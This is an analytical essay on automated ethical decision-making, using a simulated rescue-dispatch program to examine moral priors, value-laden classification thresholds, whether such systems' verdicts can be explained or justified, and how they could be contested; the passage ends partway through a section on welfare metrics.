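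The two versions can lead to opposite verdicts on Thoma's original case with 100 repetitions. Always gambling does worse about 34% of the time if the program draws one probability between 0 and 1 for the whole sequence, but only about 0.04% of the time if it draws a new one for each attempt. According to the article, this is evidence that a technical choice about where to put the randomness can decide an ethical question.

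The choice of version can change the decision, but only for a program that applies the cut-off. The expected number saved is 1.5 per attempt in every version, so an expected utility maximiser would always go to Accident 2. The article says that maximising expected utility in the long run does not favour Accident 2 when the probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It would be more accurate to say that Accident 2 fails the 0.5% test.

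The two versions also describe different situations. One draw per sequence is appropriate if the same unknown factor affects every rescue, such as whether a new type of cutting equipment works. One draw per attempt is appropriate if the chance of success depends on local conditions that vary independently between accidents. Designers may not know which description is closer to the truth, and most real services probably lie somewhere in between, but this is a factual question that records of past rescues could help to answer.

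Records would matter to the dispatcher too. Suppose she starts with no idea of the success rate, believes it is the same everywhere, and then sees the first two attempts fail. Her estimate should fall from 50% to 25%, so a third attempt would save only 0.75 people on average. If she considers only the next rescue, she should now go to Accident 1. The simulated centre never switches, because it commits to one option for the whole sequence.

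Tardif, Beaudoin and Peterson (2026) argue in *Explaining Why Instrumental Rationality is Insufficient for Ethical Behavior* that machines need epistemic rationality (forming beliefs well) as well as instrumental rationality (choosing effective means to one's goals). The dispatcher's case, which is not their example, illustrates why they might be right. A centre that maximises expected utility perfectly will still make bad decisions if it ignores what happened the last two times.

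### Lower limit first or upper limit first

Some versions of the program randomly draw the lower and upper limits of a range, then a probability within it. The order in which they draw the limits changes the average probability. If the program first draws a lower limit between 0 and 1, then an upper limit between the lower limit and 1, the lower limit averages 0.5. The upper limit averages 0.75, halfway between 0.5 and 1, so the probability averages 0.625. If the program draws the upper limit first and then a lower limit beneath it, the probability averages 0.375.

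The article tested five ways of drawing the range, with a new probability for each attempt, and found each equivalent to using a fixed probability. The expected numbers saved in the last two columns follow from those probabilities and are not in the article. An expected utility maximiser would compare them with the one person saved for certain at Accident 1.

| How the program draws the range | Equivalent probability | Expected number saved, *x* = 2 | Expected number saved, *x* = 3 |
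|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit between 0 and 0.5, upper limit between 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Lower limit first, then upper limit | 0.625 | 1.25 | 1.875 |
| Upper limit first, then lower limit | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| Random lower limit, upper limit fixed at 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Random upper limit, lower limit fixed at 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

With two people at Accident 2, where the team goes depends on the order of two lines of code. It goes to Accident 2 if the lower limit is drawn first and to Accident 1 if the upper limit is drawn first. With three people, the order alone does not change a risk-neutral centre's choice, but drawing the upper limit at random with the lower limit fixed at 0 reverses it.

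This is stronger evidence for the moral prior problem than the number of repetitions or the placement of the draws, because it also affects an expected utility maximiser. No ethical theory specifies which limit to draw first, and a programmer could easily write either version without thinking of it as a moral decision. The trace would not reveal the problem either, because it would be a long list of limits and probabilities that each looked reasonable.

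However, some of these priors look more like bugs than points on which reasonable people could disagree. A method meant to represent complete ignorance fails if it favours high or low probabilities, and a programmer would see this by printing the average of the draws. A simple fix is to draw two numbers between 0 and 1 and use the smaller as the lower limit and the larger as the upper limit. The average probability is then 0.5, and the order of the draws no longer matters.

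Even after this repair, somebody has to decide whether complete ignorance is the right assumption. With two people at Accident 2, an average probability of 0.5 makes the options equal, so even the slightest evidence about rescues of this kind would decide between them. The general rule can't provide that evidence, and explaining the team's destination would require saying where the probability came from.

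The article assumes that utility can already be quantified, and it examines only procedures based on consequentialism and expected utility. It does not claim to prove that ethical machines are impossible or that every ethical theory would cause the same trouble in a program. It recommends studying the problem case by case and using AI as a tool to help people make ethical choices, not to make the choices for them. At the rescue centre, such a tool might show the dispatcher that responding to Accident 2 saves more people on average if the chance of success is above one in three. She would then judge whether the chance is that high and whether the average is what matters.

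## Which technical choices are ethical choices

The dispatcher has to make two kinds of judgment. Records of past rescues can help her estimate the chance of success, but not decide whether to go by the average. Designers face both kinds of question, and it isn't always obvious which kind they are answering. Kraemer, van Overveld and Peterson (2011) propose a test in *Is there an ethics of algorithms?* (This is Martin Peterson, not the Clayton Peterson who ran the simulations.) An algorithm contains an essential value judgment if and only if, other things being equal, designers who accept different value judgments would have a rational reason to design it differently. A value judgment is any claim about what is good or bad, or about how things ought to be.

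The test applies to a program's design, not its output. A program that alphabetizes words has only one correct output for each input, so a programmer's values give no reason to write it one way or another. A decision aid that ranks options by criteria someone else supplies is a less obvious case. Its output, such as "X is the best option", is a value judgment, but programmers with opposite political views could have reason to write the same code, because they only have to work out what follows from the criteria. Similarly, a program that implements an ethical theory can be value-neutral, provided the theory settles everything that calls for a value judgment.

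### Heart scans and diseased cells

The real example in the 2011 paper is a magnetic resonance scan of a heart. To estimate how much blood the heart holds at each stage of a beat, software has to separate blood, which appears lighter, from muscle. A simple program counts every pixel brighter than a threshold as blood. The image is noisy and the border is blurred, so a higher threshold gives a smaller volume. Engineers typically pick a threshold that seems reasonable. Later calculations and eventually the diagnosis depend on the volume, so the threshold can determine whether a borderline patient counts as healthy. Developers also reuse this kind of code as a ready-made component, and its specification usually omits which way it tends to err.

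Kraemer and colleagues emphasise that no threshold is correct a priori, but that alone doesn't make the choice a question of ethics. Engineers could scan hearts whose volume they know from another method and adopt the threshold with the smallest error. The ethical question arises when they decide how much each kind of error counts. If an underestimate leads to missed disease and an overestimate to needless treatment, somebody has to judge how bad each one is.

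Their other example, a program that labels cells as diseased or healthy, shows this trade-off more clearly. A more sensitive program catches more diseased cells but also flags more healthy ones. A doctor will usually prefer false alarms to missed cases, but a researcher may prefer the opposite because other researchers will build on the results. Kraemer and colleagues associate the doctor's preference with Kantian ethics and the researcher's with consequentialism. This is doubtful, because a consequentialist doctor who thinks a missed case does far more harm than a false alarm will also want a sensitive program.

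### From costs to a threshold

Suppose the program estimates that a cell has probability *p* of being diseased. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a missed case (a false negative), and let correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the cell is a mistake only if the cell is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. The expected cost of not flagging it is *p* × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

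(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN)

Charles Elkan derives a more general form of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1.

If 1,000 cells each have a 30% chance of being diseased, a program with a threshold of 0.5 flags none of them and misses about 300 diseased cells. With a threshold of 0.1, it flags all of them, including about 700 healthy ones. Two designers could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to flag these cells, so the threshold is value-laden by the 2011 criterion.

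As Elkan points out, it can be rational to act as if the less likely possibility were true. For example, a card company may have good reason to block a large payment that is probably legitimate. He also shows that the decision depends on a single number, here the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both costs does not change the decision. If everybody accepts the estimated probabilities and the aim of minimising expected cost, any remaining disagreement about the cells is about this ratio.

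Many programs weigh one kind of error against another in a ratio that nobody consciously chose. Ling and Sheng (2008) explain in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that traditional classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, use a fixed probability threshold of 0.5 and so implicitly treat all errors as equally serious. A programmer who keeps this default takes a position on how bad it is to miss a disease, much as a designer who maximises expected value takes one on risk. Medical panels often reject 0.5, and *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) gives the example of guidelines on preventive treatment for healthy women at risk of breast cancer. It also notes that recommendations on colorectal cancer screening imply higher thresholds for people aged 76 to 85 than for people aged 50 to 75.

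The ratio can also be hard to find. Elkan proves that developers can get the effect of a different threshold by changing the mix of training examples. To make a missed case count nine times as much as a false alarm, they can keep the threshold at 0.5 and train the program on all the diseased cells but only one in nine of the healthy ones. Disease then looks more common than it is, and a cell with a true 30% chance of being diseased gets a score of about 79%. Anyone who read the code would see a threshold of 0.5 and might conclude that the developers thought the two errors equally bad. For the standard methods he examines, Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and applying the threshold explicitly. He recommends this for technical reasons, but it would also make the program easier to explain.

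### Should scientists only report probabilities?

Philosophers of science argued about such thresholds long before anyone applied them to ethical machines. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientific method itself requires value judgments. No amount of evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner didn't rely on the familiar points that scientists choose which problems to study and have human biases, because critics could reply that these lie outside scientific method.

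Philosophers now call the chance of making such a mistake "inductive risk". Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual significance levels, such as 5% and 1%, and the same is true of the 0.5% cut-off in the rescue simulations.

Rudner anticipated the objection that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide whether to act on it. He replied that to report that the probability is *p* is to accept the hypothesis that it is *p*, so the scientist still has to decide whether the evidence for that is good enough.

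Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, nevertheless defended the reply. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. The evidence might be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not for inoculating children. The hypothesis doesn't specify who will get the vaccine, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects it will give either the vet or the physician the wrong answer. Using the strictest standard for everybody would be too strict for the monkeys. If the scientist gives them both the probability instead, each can weigh the consequences of a mistake for their own patients.

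Jeffrey answered Rudner's further point by arguing that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He acknowledged that his view requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports hypotheses, and that it doesn't resemble ordinary science, in which textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a degree of confirmation. He allowed that such problems might be fatal to his view, but he did not think they could save Rudner's.

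The cell program has the problem Jeffrey described, because it gives the same result to users for whom errors have different consequences. If it reported that a cell was 30% likely to be diseased, the doctor and the researcher could each use their own threshold.

Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, applies the debate to machine learning. In place of the drug and the belt buckles, she uses a program that recognises human shapes. An accuracy of 70% might be acceptable if the program switches on the lights in an office, but not if a self-driving car relies on it to avoid pedestrians. She tests Jeffrey's solution on COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Judges in the United States use the scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. The company's guide places the score at the assessment stage and leaves later steps to practitioners, so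 a defender could say that the judge takes the inductive risk. Johnson also considers whether Jeffrey's view might suit machines better than scientists, because computing power could bring machines closer to ideal probabilistic reasoning.

She has two main replies. First, studies indicate that risk scores sway judges, often widening sentencing disparities for marginalised groups, so reporting a number is not harmless. Second, most machine learning programs do more than report probabilities, because people use them to classify cases and automate decisions. The first reply depends on how people treat a particular score, which presumably varies. The second is decisive for a fully automated rescue centre, because it has to choose where to send its team.

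Even a program that only reports results has to report them in some form. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks critics were right to attack Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly by generalising his assumption about the form in which they communicate results. For example, if a cell program reported "low", "medium" or "high" instead of 30%, somebody would have to choose where each category began. Kraemer and colleagues suggest that programs could tell users when a case is near the borderline. This would help, but somebody would also have to decide what counts as near.

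### Do moral priors go beyond value-laden choices?

*Automated ethical decision, value-ladenness, and the moral prior problem* claims that some choices that are neutral by the 2011 criterion still settle an ethical output. In its example, users set the cut-off and the chance of success, so the rest of the program contains no obvious value judgments. The output still depends on how the programmer represents ignorance, for example on whether the program draws the lower or the upper limit of a probability range first. A programmer doesn't need a moral view to choose between these orders, so the article concludes that the moral prior problem is not just about value-laden algorithms.

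Whether this is right depends on what counts as a rational reason. Suppose a programmer knows that, with two people at Accident 2, the order of the draws decides where the team goes. If she thinks rescue services should not gamble with lives, she has a reason to draw the upper limit first, which sends the team to Accident 1. The choice then seems value-laden after all. If reasons like hers count, any line of code that changes an ethical output could be value-laden to someone who knew its effects, and moral priors would add little to the 2011 criterion.

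But the criterion compares algorithms that perform the same task. Here the task is to represent complete ignorance of the chance of success, and both orders are biased. A programmer's moral views don't make either order a better representation of ignorance. On this stricter reading, the order of the draws is neutral even though it determines the output, so the article is right that the two ideas are different.

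This doesn't reveal a special limit of ethical machines, though. A typing error that made the program count eight people at an accident instead of three could also determine where the team went. It would be a serious fault in the program, but hardly a problem for machine ethics as a field.

Other choices look technical until someone discovers whom they harm. Johnson, who draws on the philosopher Helen Longino, gives the example of the sleeping pill Ambien. The clinical trials did not account for average metabolic differences between men and women, and in 1992 the US regulator approved the drug with the same recommended dose for both. Twenty years later, research found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice what they should, which left many women unfit to drive the next morning. A single dose is simpler, and scientists usually regard simplicity as a purely scientific virtue. Johnson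 concludes that nobody can draw a firm line between scientific values like simplicity and ethical ones. A weaker conclusion is that a choice can seem neutral given what its designers know and become value-laden when they learn more. Anyone who knew about the metabolic difference and still recommended one dose would be making an ethical choice.

### Ethical, empirical and arbitrary choices

The 2011 criterion has only two categories, and "neutral" covers choices that have little in common. Neither Kraemer and colleagues nor the article on moral priors divides the neutral choices further. The three groups below are this report's own, and they sort some of the choices from the rescue simulations by what would settle each one.

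| Choice | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The 0.5% cut-off | Ethical | An argument about acceptable risk |
| Measuring utility in lives, not years of life | Ethical | An argument about what is valuable |
| The chance of success at Accident 2 | Empirical | Records of similar rescues |
| Whether the same unknown factor affects every rescue | Empirical | A comparison of success rates between centres |
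| Which limit to draw first | Arbitrary | A method that treats both limits alike |
| The random seed | Arbitrary | The exact formula |

The arbitrary choices are the easiest to deal with. Testers can change the seed or the order of the draws and run the program again. If the team's destination changes, there was no good reason to send it to one accident rather than the other, and an honest explanation would include this. A different cut-off may also change the destination, but that isn't a fault, because the cut-off is supposed to affect the result.

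Some choices don't fit into one group. The number of repetitions is partly a forecast of how often the dilemma will arise, but designers also have to decide whether to count the rescues at one centre or at every centre that uses the software, which is the moral proxy problem again. The width of the range for an unknown probability is also hard to classify. The article on moral priors calls it an epistemic issue (one about what to believe), but treats it as ethical for the sake of argument so that users can choose the setting.

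Rudner's argument also applies to the empirical group, because values affect how much evidence is enough to answer a question of fact. Suppose that records of 200 rescues suggest that outcomes at different centres are independent, and the designers rely on this to justify always gambling on Accident 2. If they are wrong, they could be greatly underestimating the chance that the gambles will save fewer people than the certain rescues would, as in the earlier example of a shared success rate. Designers who would find that outcome terrible have a reason to collect more records first.

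### Leaving the ethical settings to users

Kraemer and colleagues think designers should leave ethical choices to users as far as possible, and otherwise at least make their own ethical assumptions easy to identify. For instance, software could let users switch between preferring false positives and preferring false negatives. A doctor could then use a lower threshold for a patient with a severe condition and a higher one for a patient in good health, to avoid unnecessary surgery. Thoma argued for adjustable risk settings on the basis of reasonable disagreement. Kraemer and colleagues also appeal to expertise, since a software designer may lack the medical training to make the decision. The switch helps with explanation too, because a doctor who has chosen the threshold can tell the patient why.

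But designers would still have to choose which settings to offer and connect each one to the rest of the program. Imaging software contains many filters and thresholds, and Kraemer and colleagues see little hope of optimising the whole chain to reduce missed cases, so someone would have to work out what a switch marked "prefer false positives" should do at each stage. Kraemer and colleagues also acknowledge that users may find it too difficult to express their ethical views in numbers. User settings wouldn't remove the arbitrary choices either. A user of the rescue program could set every ethical parameter carefully and still get a destination that depended on the order of the draws.

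The user may not always be the right person to choose, either. The doctor sets the threshold, but the patient suffers from a missed disease or a needless operation. A doctor can discuss the threshold with one patient, but not with the thousands of people whose scans a screening program checks. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that the public should deliberate and set an acceptable failure rate before anyone deploys a system. The rate and the reasons for it would go into the certification record, where the people affected could contest them. For a cell program, the people deliberating would also need to agree on what counts as a failure, because a 5% failure rate could consist mostly of missed cases or mostly of false alarms.

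If the designers disclose nothing, users may still be able to work out how heavily a program weighs missed cases against false alarms. *Ethics2vec* (2025) describes a simulation of 20 programs, each with the best threshold for a different ratio of these weights. A user who knew the inputs, the program's actions and the correct answers for a set of cases could estimate how detections trade off against false alarms, and calculate the ratio from that. The method assumes that the designers chose the threshold to minimise average loss. If an engineer instead picked 0.1 because it seemed reasonable, the user would still infer that a missed case counts nine times as much as a false alarm. This would accurately describe the program's behaviour, even though the engineer never compared the two.

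## Whether the output is the system's own decision

A patient might ask why that program treats a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm, but neither the engineer nor the program made that decision. Peterson and Broersen's claim about explanation concerns gaps of this kind.

### The argument in steps

The claim in *Understanding the Limits of Explainable Ethical AI* is that some value-laden technical choices "cannot be explained as decisions made by the system". The reasoning behind it can be reconstructed like this:

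1. The output of an automated ethical decision procedure depends on design choices.
2. The ethical theory behind the procedure does not dictate these choices.
3. The procedure did not make them either, because it needs them before it can run.
4. An account of the procedure can explain a choice as the system's decision only if the procedure made that choice.
5. So an account of the procedure cannot explain the design choices as the system's decisions, even though they help determine its output.

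The rescue centre example, with two people at Accident 2, fits every step. The team's destination depends on whether the program draws the lower or the upper limit of its probability range first. Consequentialism has no rule about the order of the draws, and the program never compared the two orders.

But Step 1 has to be checked for each case. With five people at Accident 2, all five ways of drawing the range in the simulations give an expected number of at least 1.25, so the team goes there whichever the programmer picked. Anyone who uses the argument to criticise a particular verdict needs to show that a different choice would have changed it.

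Step 2 is false of some choices. If the designers adopt expected utility theory and use utility to measure value, the theory dictates risk neutrality. But they could have adopted Buchak's theory instead, and since no theory dictates its own adoption, their choice of theory is still undictated.

If the steps hold, the verdict is not entirely the system's own, but it may still have an explanation. For example, the team went to Accident 2 because the program calculated that the expected number of people saved was 1.25 there and only one at Accident 1. The figure was 1.25 because the program's average probability was 0.625, and the average was 0.625 because a programmer wrote the line for the lower limit first. This explanation is complete, although its last part is about a programmer. It is also consistent with the quoted claim, which is only that the choices are not explicable *as the system's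 decisions*. But Peterson and Broersen also ask whether autonomous ethical agents can count as explainable AI systems at all, and the five steps alone do not justify answering no.

The designers are not full authors of the output either. A satellite navigation system may send a driver down a lane its programmers have never heard of. They decided that it should minimise travel time, not which lane it should choose. Likewise, the designers of the rescue centre know nothing about today's accidents.

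Whether the output is the system's own decision matters more for ethical verdicts than for driving routes, because people may be asked to defer to the system's ethics. Peterson notes a common suggestion that people should accept what ethical machines do because the machines are ethical. This would make sense if the machine had worked out the ethics for itself. But if its verdict depends on settings that someone else chose, people who defer to the machine are partly deferring to that person, probably without knowing it.

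One web search found no direct reply to Peterson and Broersen's article. A critic could be expected to raise the four objections below, and the replies draw on related work where it exists.

### An explanation can mention the designers

A good explanation of a bridge's ten-tonne weight limit will mention the engineer's safety margin, and the explanation is no worse because a person chose that margin. In the same way, a rescue centre could tell a bereaved family that the system's designers set the cut-off at 0.5%, and why.

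Peterson and Broersen can accept this, because it explains a decision the designers made. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, describes how the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his colleagues combine two questions in a single principle of explicability: "How does it work?" and "Who is responsible for the way it works?" An account of the procedure answers only the first. The family would also get an answer to the second, which has to name people.

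Sometimes the designers have no reason to give. Peterson holds that an ethical choice is one that can be explained by the values or principles it aims to satisfy. "I happened to write the lower limit first" explains how the team ended up at Accident 2 but does not meet that standard.

This objection therefore works against anyone who says that the verdict is inexplicable. It does not make the system the author.

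### People do not choose their first values either

A dispatcher who refuses to gamble with lives may have got her caution from her parents, whom she didn't choose, but the refusal is still her decision. If the rescue program's output isn't its own decision because its values came from elsewhere, then it seems that her refusal isn't her own decision either.

Hakli and Mäkelä argue in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) that robots would not be fit to be held morally responsible, even if they had all the capacities that moral agency requires, because of their history. They make the same argument in an earlier paper, *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), where they say that having been engineered would undermine robots' autonomy. Both papers use the philosopher Alfred Mele's account, in which a person's autonomy depends partly on how they acquired their values.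 In one of Mele's examples, brainwashers secretly give a professor the values of a more industrious colleague. The two professors now have the same values, but only the colleague holds them autonomously. A robot's values would have a history more like the brainwashed professor's.

Hakli and Mäkelä also suggest comparing robots with animals, groups, children and adults. The comparison with children seems to weaken the history argument. A small child's values come from other people almost as completely as a robot's do, yet nobody concludes that the child can never become an autonomous adult.

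Even deliberate design may not undermine autonomy. Suppose doctors select an embryo because they expect it to become a cautious adult. She grows up, hears the arguments for gambling on Accident 2, and remains cautious. It would be strange to say her decisions belong to the doctors. Philosophers discuss such "design cases" in debates about free will, and many theories allow that the designed person is responsible. Her autonomy seems to depend more on what she can do with her values than on where they came from.

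This gives Peterson and Broersen a reply that doesn't depend on a theory about history. In his discussion of moral relativism, Peterson points out that individuals and groups can criticise their own values. The dispatcher might follow the average for years and then conclude that the average isn't what matters. The rescue program cannot reach such a conclusion about its cut-off, and would apply a cut-off of 50% in the same way as one of 0.5%.

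Other systems may be less limited. A language model can criticize the 0.5% cut-off if asked, but the criticism would not affect the rescues unless the system's operators allowed the system to change the cut-off. The system would then need some way to judge the alternatives.

### Could a system choose its own settings?

Suppose the designers let the rescue program choose its own cut-off by simulating several and keeping the best. The program makes the choice, but the test for "best" determines the result. If the test is the highest average number of people saved, then in Thoma's original case the program will choose a cut-off so high that it always gambles. If the test is the lowest chance of saving fewer people than the certain rescues would, it will choose a cut-off of zero and never gamble.

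The designers could let the program choose the test as well, but then it would need a criterion for choosing between tests. The series of criteria must either continue forever, circle back on itself, or stop at a criterion that the program did not choose.

No one can build a program with an infinite series of criteria. A circular series is possible, but it doesn't settle which criterion to use. A program that ranks tests by how many people they save on average will put "average number saved" first, and one that ranks them by the chance of doing worse than the certain rescues will put that test first. Each test comes first by its own standard, so coming first can't show which test is better. Peterson says in a footnote that a person who wanted to evaluate all principles and values would similarly need an external standpoint or risk circularity. So in practice, a program that selects its own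 settings still relies on some criterion it did not select, and step 3 is true of that criterion.

Babic and colleagues describe a case where data would help a great deal in setting a system's parameters. A law school might agree to judge applicants only on their college grades and admission test scores, without knowing how much weight to give each. Machine learning could find the weights that admit the most talented students. The system would be setting its own parameters in a real sense, but only after the school had decided to look for talent and chosen how to measure it, so data would not end the regress.

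"Can automated ethical decision systems be explained?" argues that data, including data about people's opinions, do not determine which ethical principle to adopt. Slavery would have been wrong even if everyone had approved of it. A rescue program could set its cut-off at the median answer in an opinion survey, but that would rely on the principle that the median answer is the right one to follow.

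The regress is a good reply to the objection, but it applies to people as well. The dispatcher's reflection has to stop somewhere, so if the full author of a decision must have chosen every criterion behind it, no decision has a full author. She differs from the program in that she can reconsider any one of her values while relying on the others.

The regress also matters less when plausible criteria agree. If there are five people at Accident 2 and a 50% chance of saving them, a risk-neutral centre will gamble, and so will Buchak's cautious agent with r(p) = p². The decision would be the same whichever of these two attitudes the program had selected, and for whatever reason.

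### Would a complete list be enough?

Perhaps the designers could publish every choice they made and its effect on the output. Everyone could then see how the verdict came about, whether the decision was the system's or the designers'.

One difficulty is that the effect of a choice can depend on other choices. Suppose there are three people at Accident 2. The table gives the score of a rescue attempt there, calculated from the formulas in earlier sections, for two orders of drawing the limits and two attitudes to risk. A rescue attempt at Accident 1 always scores 1.

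| Order of the draws | Risk neutral | Cautious, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit first | 1.88 | 1.17 |
| Upper limit first | 1.13 | 0.42 |

A risk-neutral program that draws the lower limit first goes to Accident 2. It still goes there if the designers change only the order of the draws or only make the program cautious. It goes to Accident 1 only if they do both. A list made by testing one choice at a time would show that neither had any effect.

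Testing every combination of choices soon becomes impractical. Twenty choices with two options each have more than a million combinations, so the designers would have to judge which ones were worth testing. They also couldn't test choices that nobody noticed, such as a default threshold of 0.5.

But if the list were complete, it would be hard to say what more an *explanation* should contain, so to that extent the objection is right. The people affected might still feel that nobody had answered them. Babic and colleagues imagine a parent asking a child to explain why he threw a rock at a window. The child starts to describe how he moved his left arm and bent over to reach the rock. The parent will interrupt, because the question was why he thought it was acceptable. A complete list of settings is like the child's answer, because it accounts for everything that happened but gives no reason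 to think the settings were acceptable. Similarly, full transparency did not excuse the organ algorithm that penalised drivers of red sports cars.

### Asking for a justification instead

Babic and colleagues conclude that what really matters to people subject to automated decisions is a right to a justification, not a right to an explanation. They compare this with an appeal court. In many appeals in American federal courts, the judge accepts the facts as the trial court found them and asks whether the trial judge made serious legal errors. She doesn't investigate what really moved the trial judge, who may be a former prosecutor with a bias towards the police. The true causes may be hidden even from the trial judge himself. (Evidence of a bribe would be an exception.)

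If this is the right demand, the limit that Peterson and Broersen describe matters much less. A cut-off can be defensible even if the system didn't choose it. The rescue centre's designers could argue that a 0.5% chance of saving fewer people is acceptable, without saying how they arrived at the figure. They would have no such argument for drawing the lower limit first. Babic and colleagues add that if an algorithmic decision is unjustified, the people responsible for it are blameworthy, so their demand is also addressed to people, not the machine.

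Babic and colleagues don't think that every decision calls for a justification. Requiring one for each prediction in high-frequency trading would make little sense, whereas decisions about scarce resources such as medical care do call for one. For cases in between, they suggest that people could apply for a justification, much as they can apply for an appeal. A rescue centre with one team and two accidents would presumably have to provide one. This would force the centre to commit to a reason that others could challenge, and would show respect for the people it failed to help. Babic and colleagues are aware that organisations can misuse justifications to placate people, and they are sceptical about letting machines produce them.

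It is less clear that justification can replace explanation altogether. In another of their examples, a policy of treating the sickest flu patients first leads to Black patients being four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. The policy may still be sound if the white patients are sicker overall, but it may not be if illness in Black patients is harder to identify, so that the sickest often go untreated. Whether the policy is justified therefore depends on why the imbalance arose, so justifying it requires a causal explanation. That explanation need not come from inside the model, since a hospital could check how many of the refused patients turned out to be seriously ill.

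The same is true of the rescue centre. Its defence, "We go where we expect to save the most people", stops sounding reasonable once someone discovers that the expectation depends on the order of two lines of code.

### Who is owed an explanation

Cheon gives explanation this supporting role. Cheon agrees that people can reasonably take a pill without knowing how it works, if it has proved safe and effective and they know when to use it. But where people are entitled to a fair process, Cheon argues, good results are not enough, and explicability is a crucial means of examining whether the use of an algorithm is fair and justifiable.

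Cheon treats explicability as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a stronger moral reason overrides it. The people affected by a decision are owed explanations so that their trust is warranted, rather than merely increased. The people who use the algorithm to make decisions are owed explanations so that they can stay in control, because they have to judge when to accept or reject a recommendation. At the rescue centre, the people affected include the victims and their families, and the user is the dispatcher. If she knew that the program drew the lower limit first, she would know that it was treating complete ignorance as a 62.5% chance of success, and she could correct for that.

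The philosopher Scott Robbins objects that explanations do not help the people affected. A loan applicant may learn that she was rejected because her debts are too high for her income, but still be unable to tell whether that reason is fair. Cheon replies that the applicant may also need background knowledge, but that this doesn't make the explanation unnecessary. Similarly, the figures 1.25 and 1 alone would mean little to the family of someone left at Accident 1, but an expert acting for the family could not do much without those figures.

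Cheon assigns the duty to provide the explanation first to developers, because only they can directly make an algorithm explicable. The organisations that adopt the algorithm and the regulators share this duty, because they contribute to its development and use. Cheon's view of trust in algorithms draws on the philosopher Karen Jones, who holds that trustworthy people are competent and also treat the fact that someone is counting on them to do something as a strong reason to do it. An artefact can be competent, but it can't respond to trust in that way. Cheon concludes that people trust or distrust the wider arrangement of people, institutions and technology. Peterson and Broersen's argument also makes people necessary, since only they can give the designers' reasons.

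Cheon acknowledges that emergency services may have no time to generate detailed explanations. That would excuse the rescue centre from explaining a dispatch while the team is waiting to leave, but not the designers from explaining the cut-off, which they chose long before the accident.

Cheon is mainly concerned with machine learning that is too complex even for engineers to follow. A programmer could read all of the rescue program in an afternoon, but she still wouldn't learn why the lower limit came first. Designers' reasons can be as hard to find in a simple program as in a complex one, so the case for a duty to explain shouldn't rest on complexity alone.

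### Contesting artificial moral agents

A person who receives an explanation or justification may reject it and want to challenge the decision. *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (Aijaz, 2024) proposes a framework with five grounds for challenging machines that are said to make moral decisions. The examples in the last column apply these grounds to the rescue centre and are not Aijaz's.

| Ground | Complaint | Example |
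|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The decision conflicts with a valid ethical theory or an accepted guideline | It is wrong to give up a certain rescue for a gamble |
| Epistemological | The system relied on false, missing or irrelevant information | Records put the chance of success at 30%, not 50% |
| Explainable | Nobody can tell what led to the decision | The centre cannot say why it expected to save 1.25 people |
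| Empirical | The decision does not work as intended in practice | Gambling has saved fewer people than certain rescues would have |
| Evaluative | People cannot give feedback, intervene or override | The dispatcher has no way to redirect the team |

A challenger also identifies the stage of development that the complaint concerns and how far the harm extends, from one individual to the whole world. Aijaz suggests assigning numbers to both to show how urgent a challenge is. Because the challenger chooses the numbers, they are not an independent measure.

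Aijaz considers the evaluative ground the most important. On this view, ethics is so subjective that human decisions should take precedence over the machine's. The regress of criteria supports a similar conclusion without assuming that ethics is subjective. If a program always relies on some criterion it cannot examine, someone should be able to examine it.

The framework has limits, several of which Aijaz acknowledges. Challenges usually come after a product is already in use, and in healthcare or warfare there may not be time for one. A problem that affects one person is also harder to contest than one that affects a community. The legal routes are unclear, and at a rescue centre the people with the strongest complaints may be dead.

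Another difficulty is that the framework treats the machine as the moral agent. Under the ethical ground, for example, a challenger can argue that the machine is not virtuous. If Peterson and Broersen are right, many challenges should target the designers instead. Aijaz's stages of development help because they let a challenger object to the original concept or design as well as to a particular decision. Overriding the machine helps only the people in one emergency. If the dispatcher redirects her team to Accident 1, every other centre with the same software will still draw the lower limit first.

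## How metrics and aggregation rules settle outcomes

Centres that use the same software also use the same measure of success. Thoma stipulated that every life in her rescue case counts equally, but the designers of a real centre must decide what to count before the program can compare anything.

Suppose the team can save either one person who would live for another 50 years or three people who would each live for another 10. (This case is invented, and its arithmetic comes from no published source.) Counting lives favours the three people. Counting years of life favours the one person, by 50 to 30. The designers might also discount future years, which means counting each year for slightly less than the year before. At a rate of 3.5%, a person with *T* years left counts for

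1/1.035 + 1/1.035² + … + 1/1.035ᵀ = (1 − 1.035⁻ᵀ)/0.035

discounted years. This comes to about 23.5 for the one person and 8.3 for each of the three, or 24.9 in total, so the team should save the three after all. At 3% the one person wins again, by 25.7 to 25.6.

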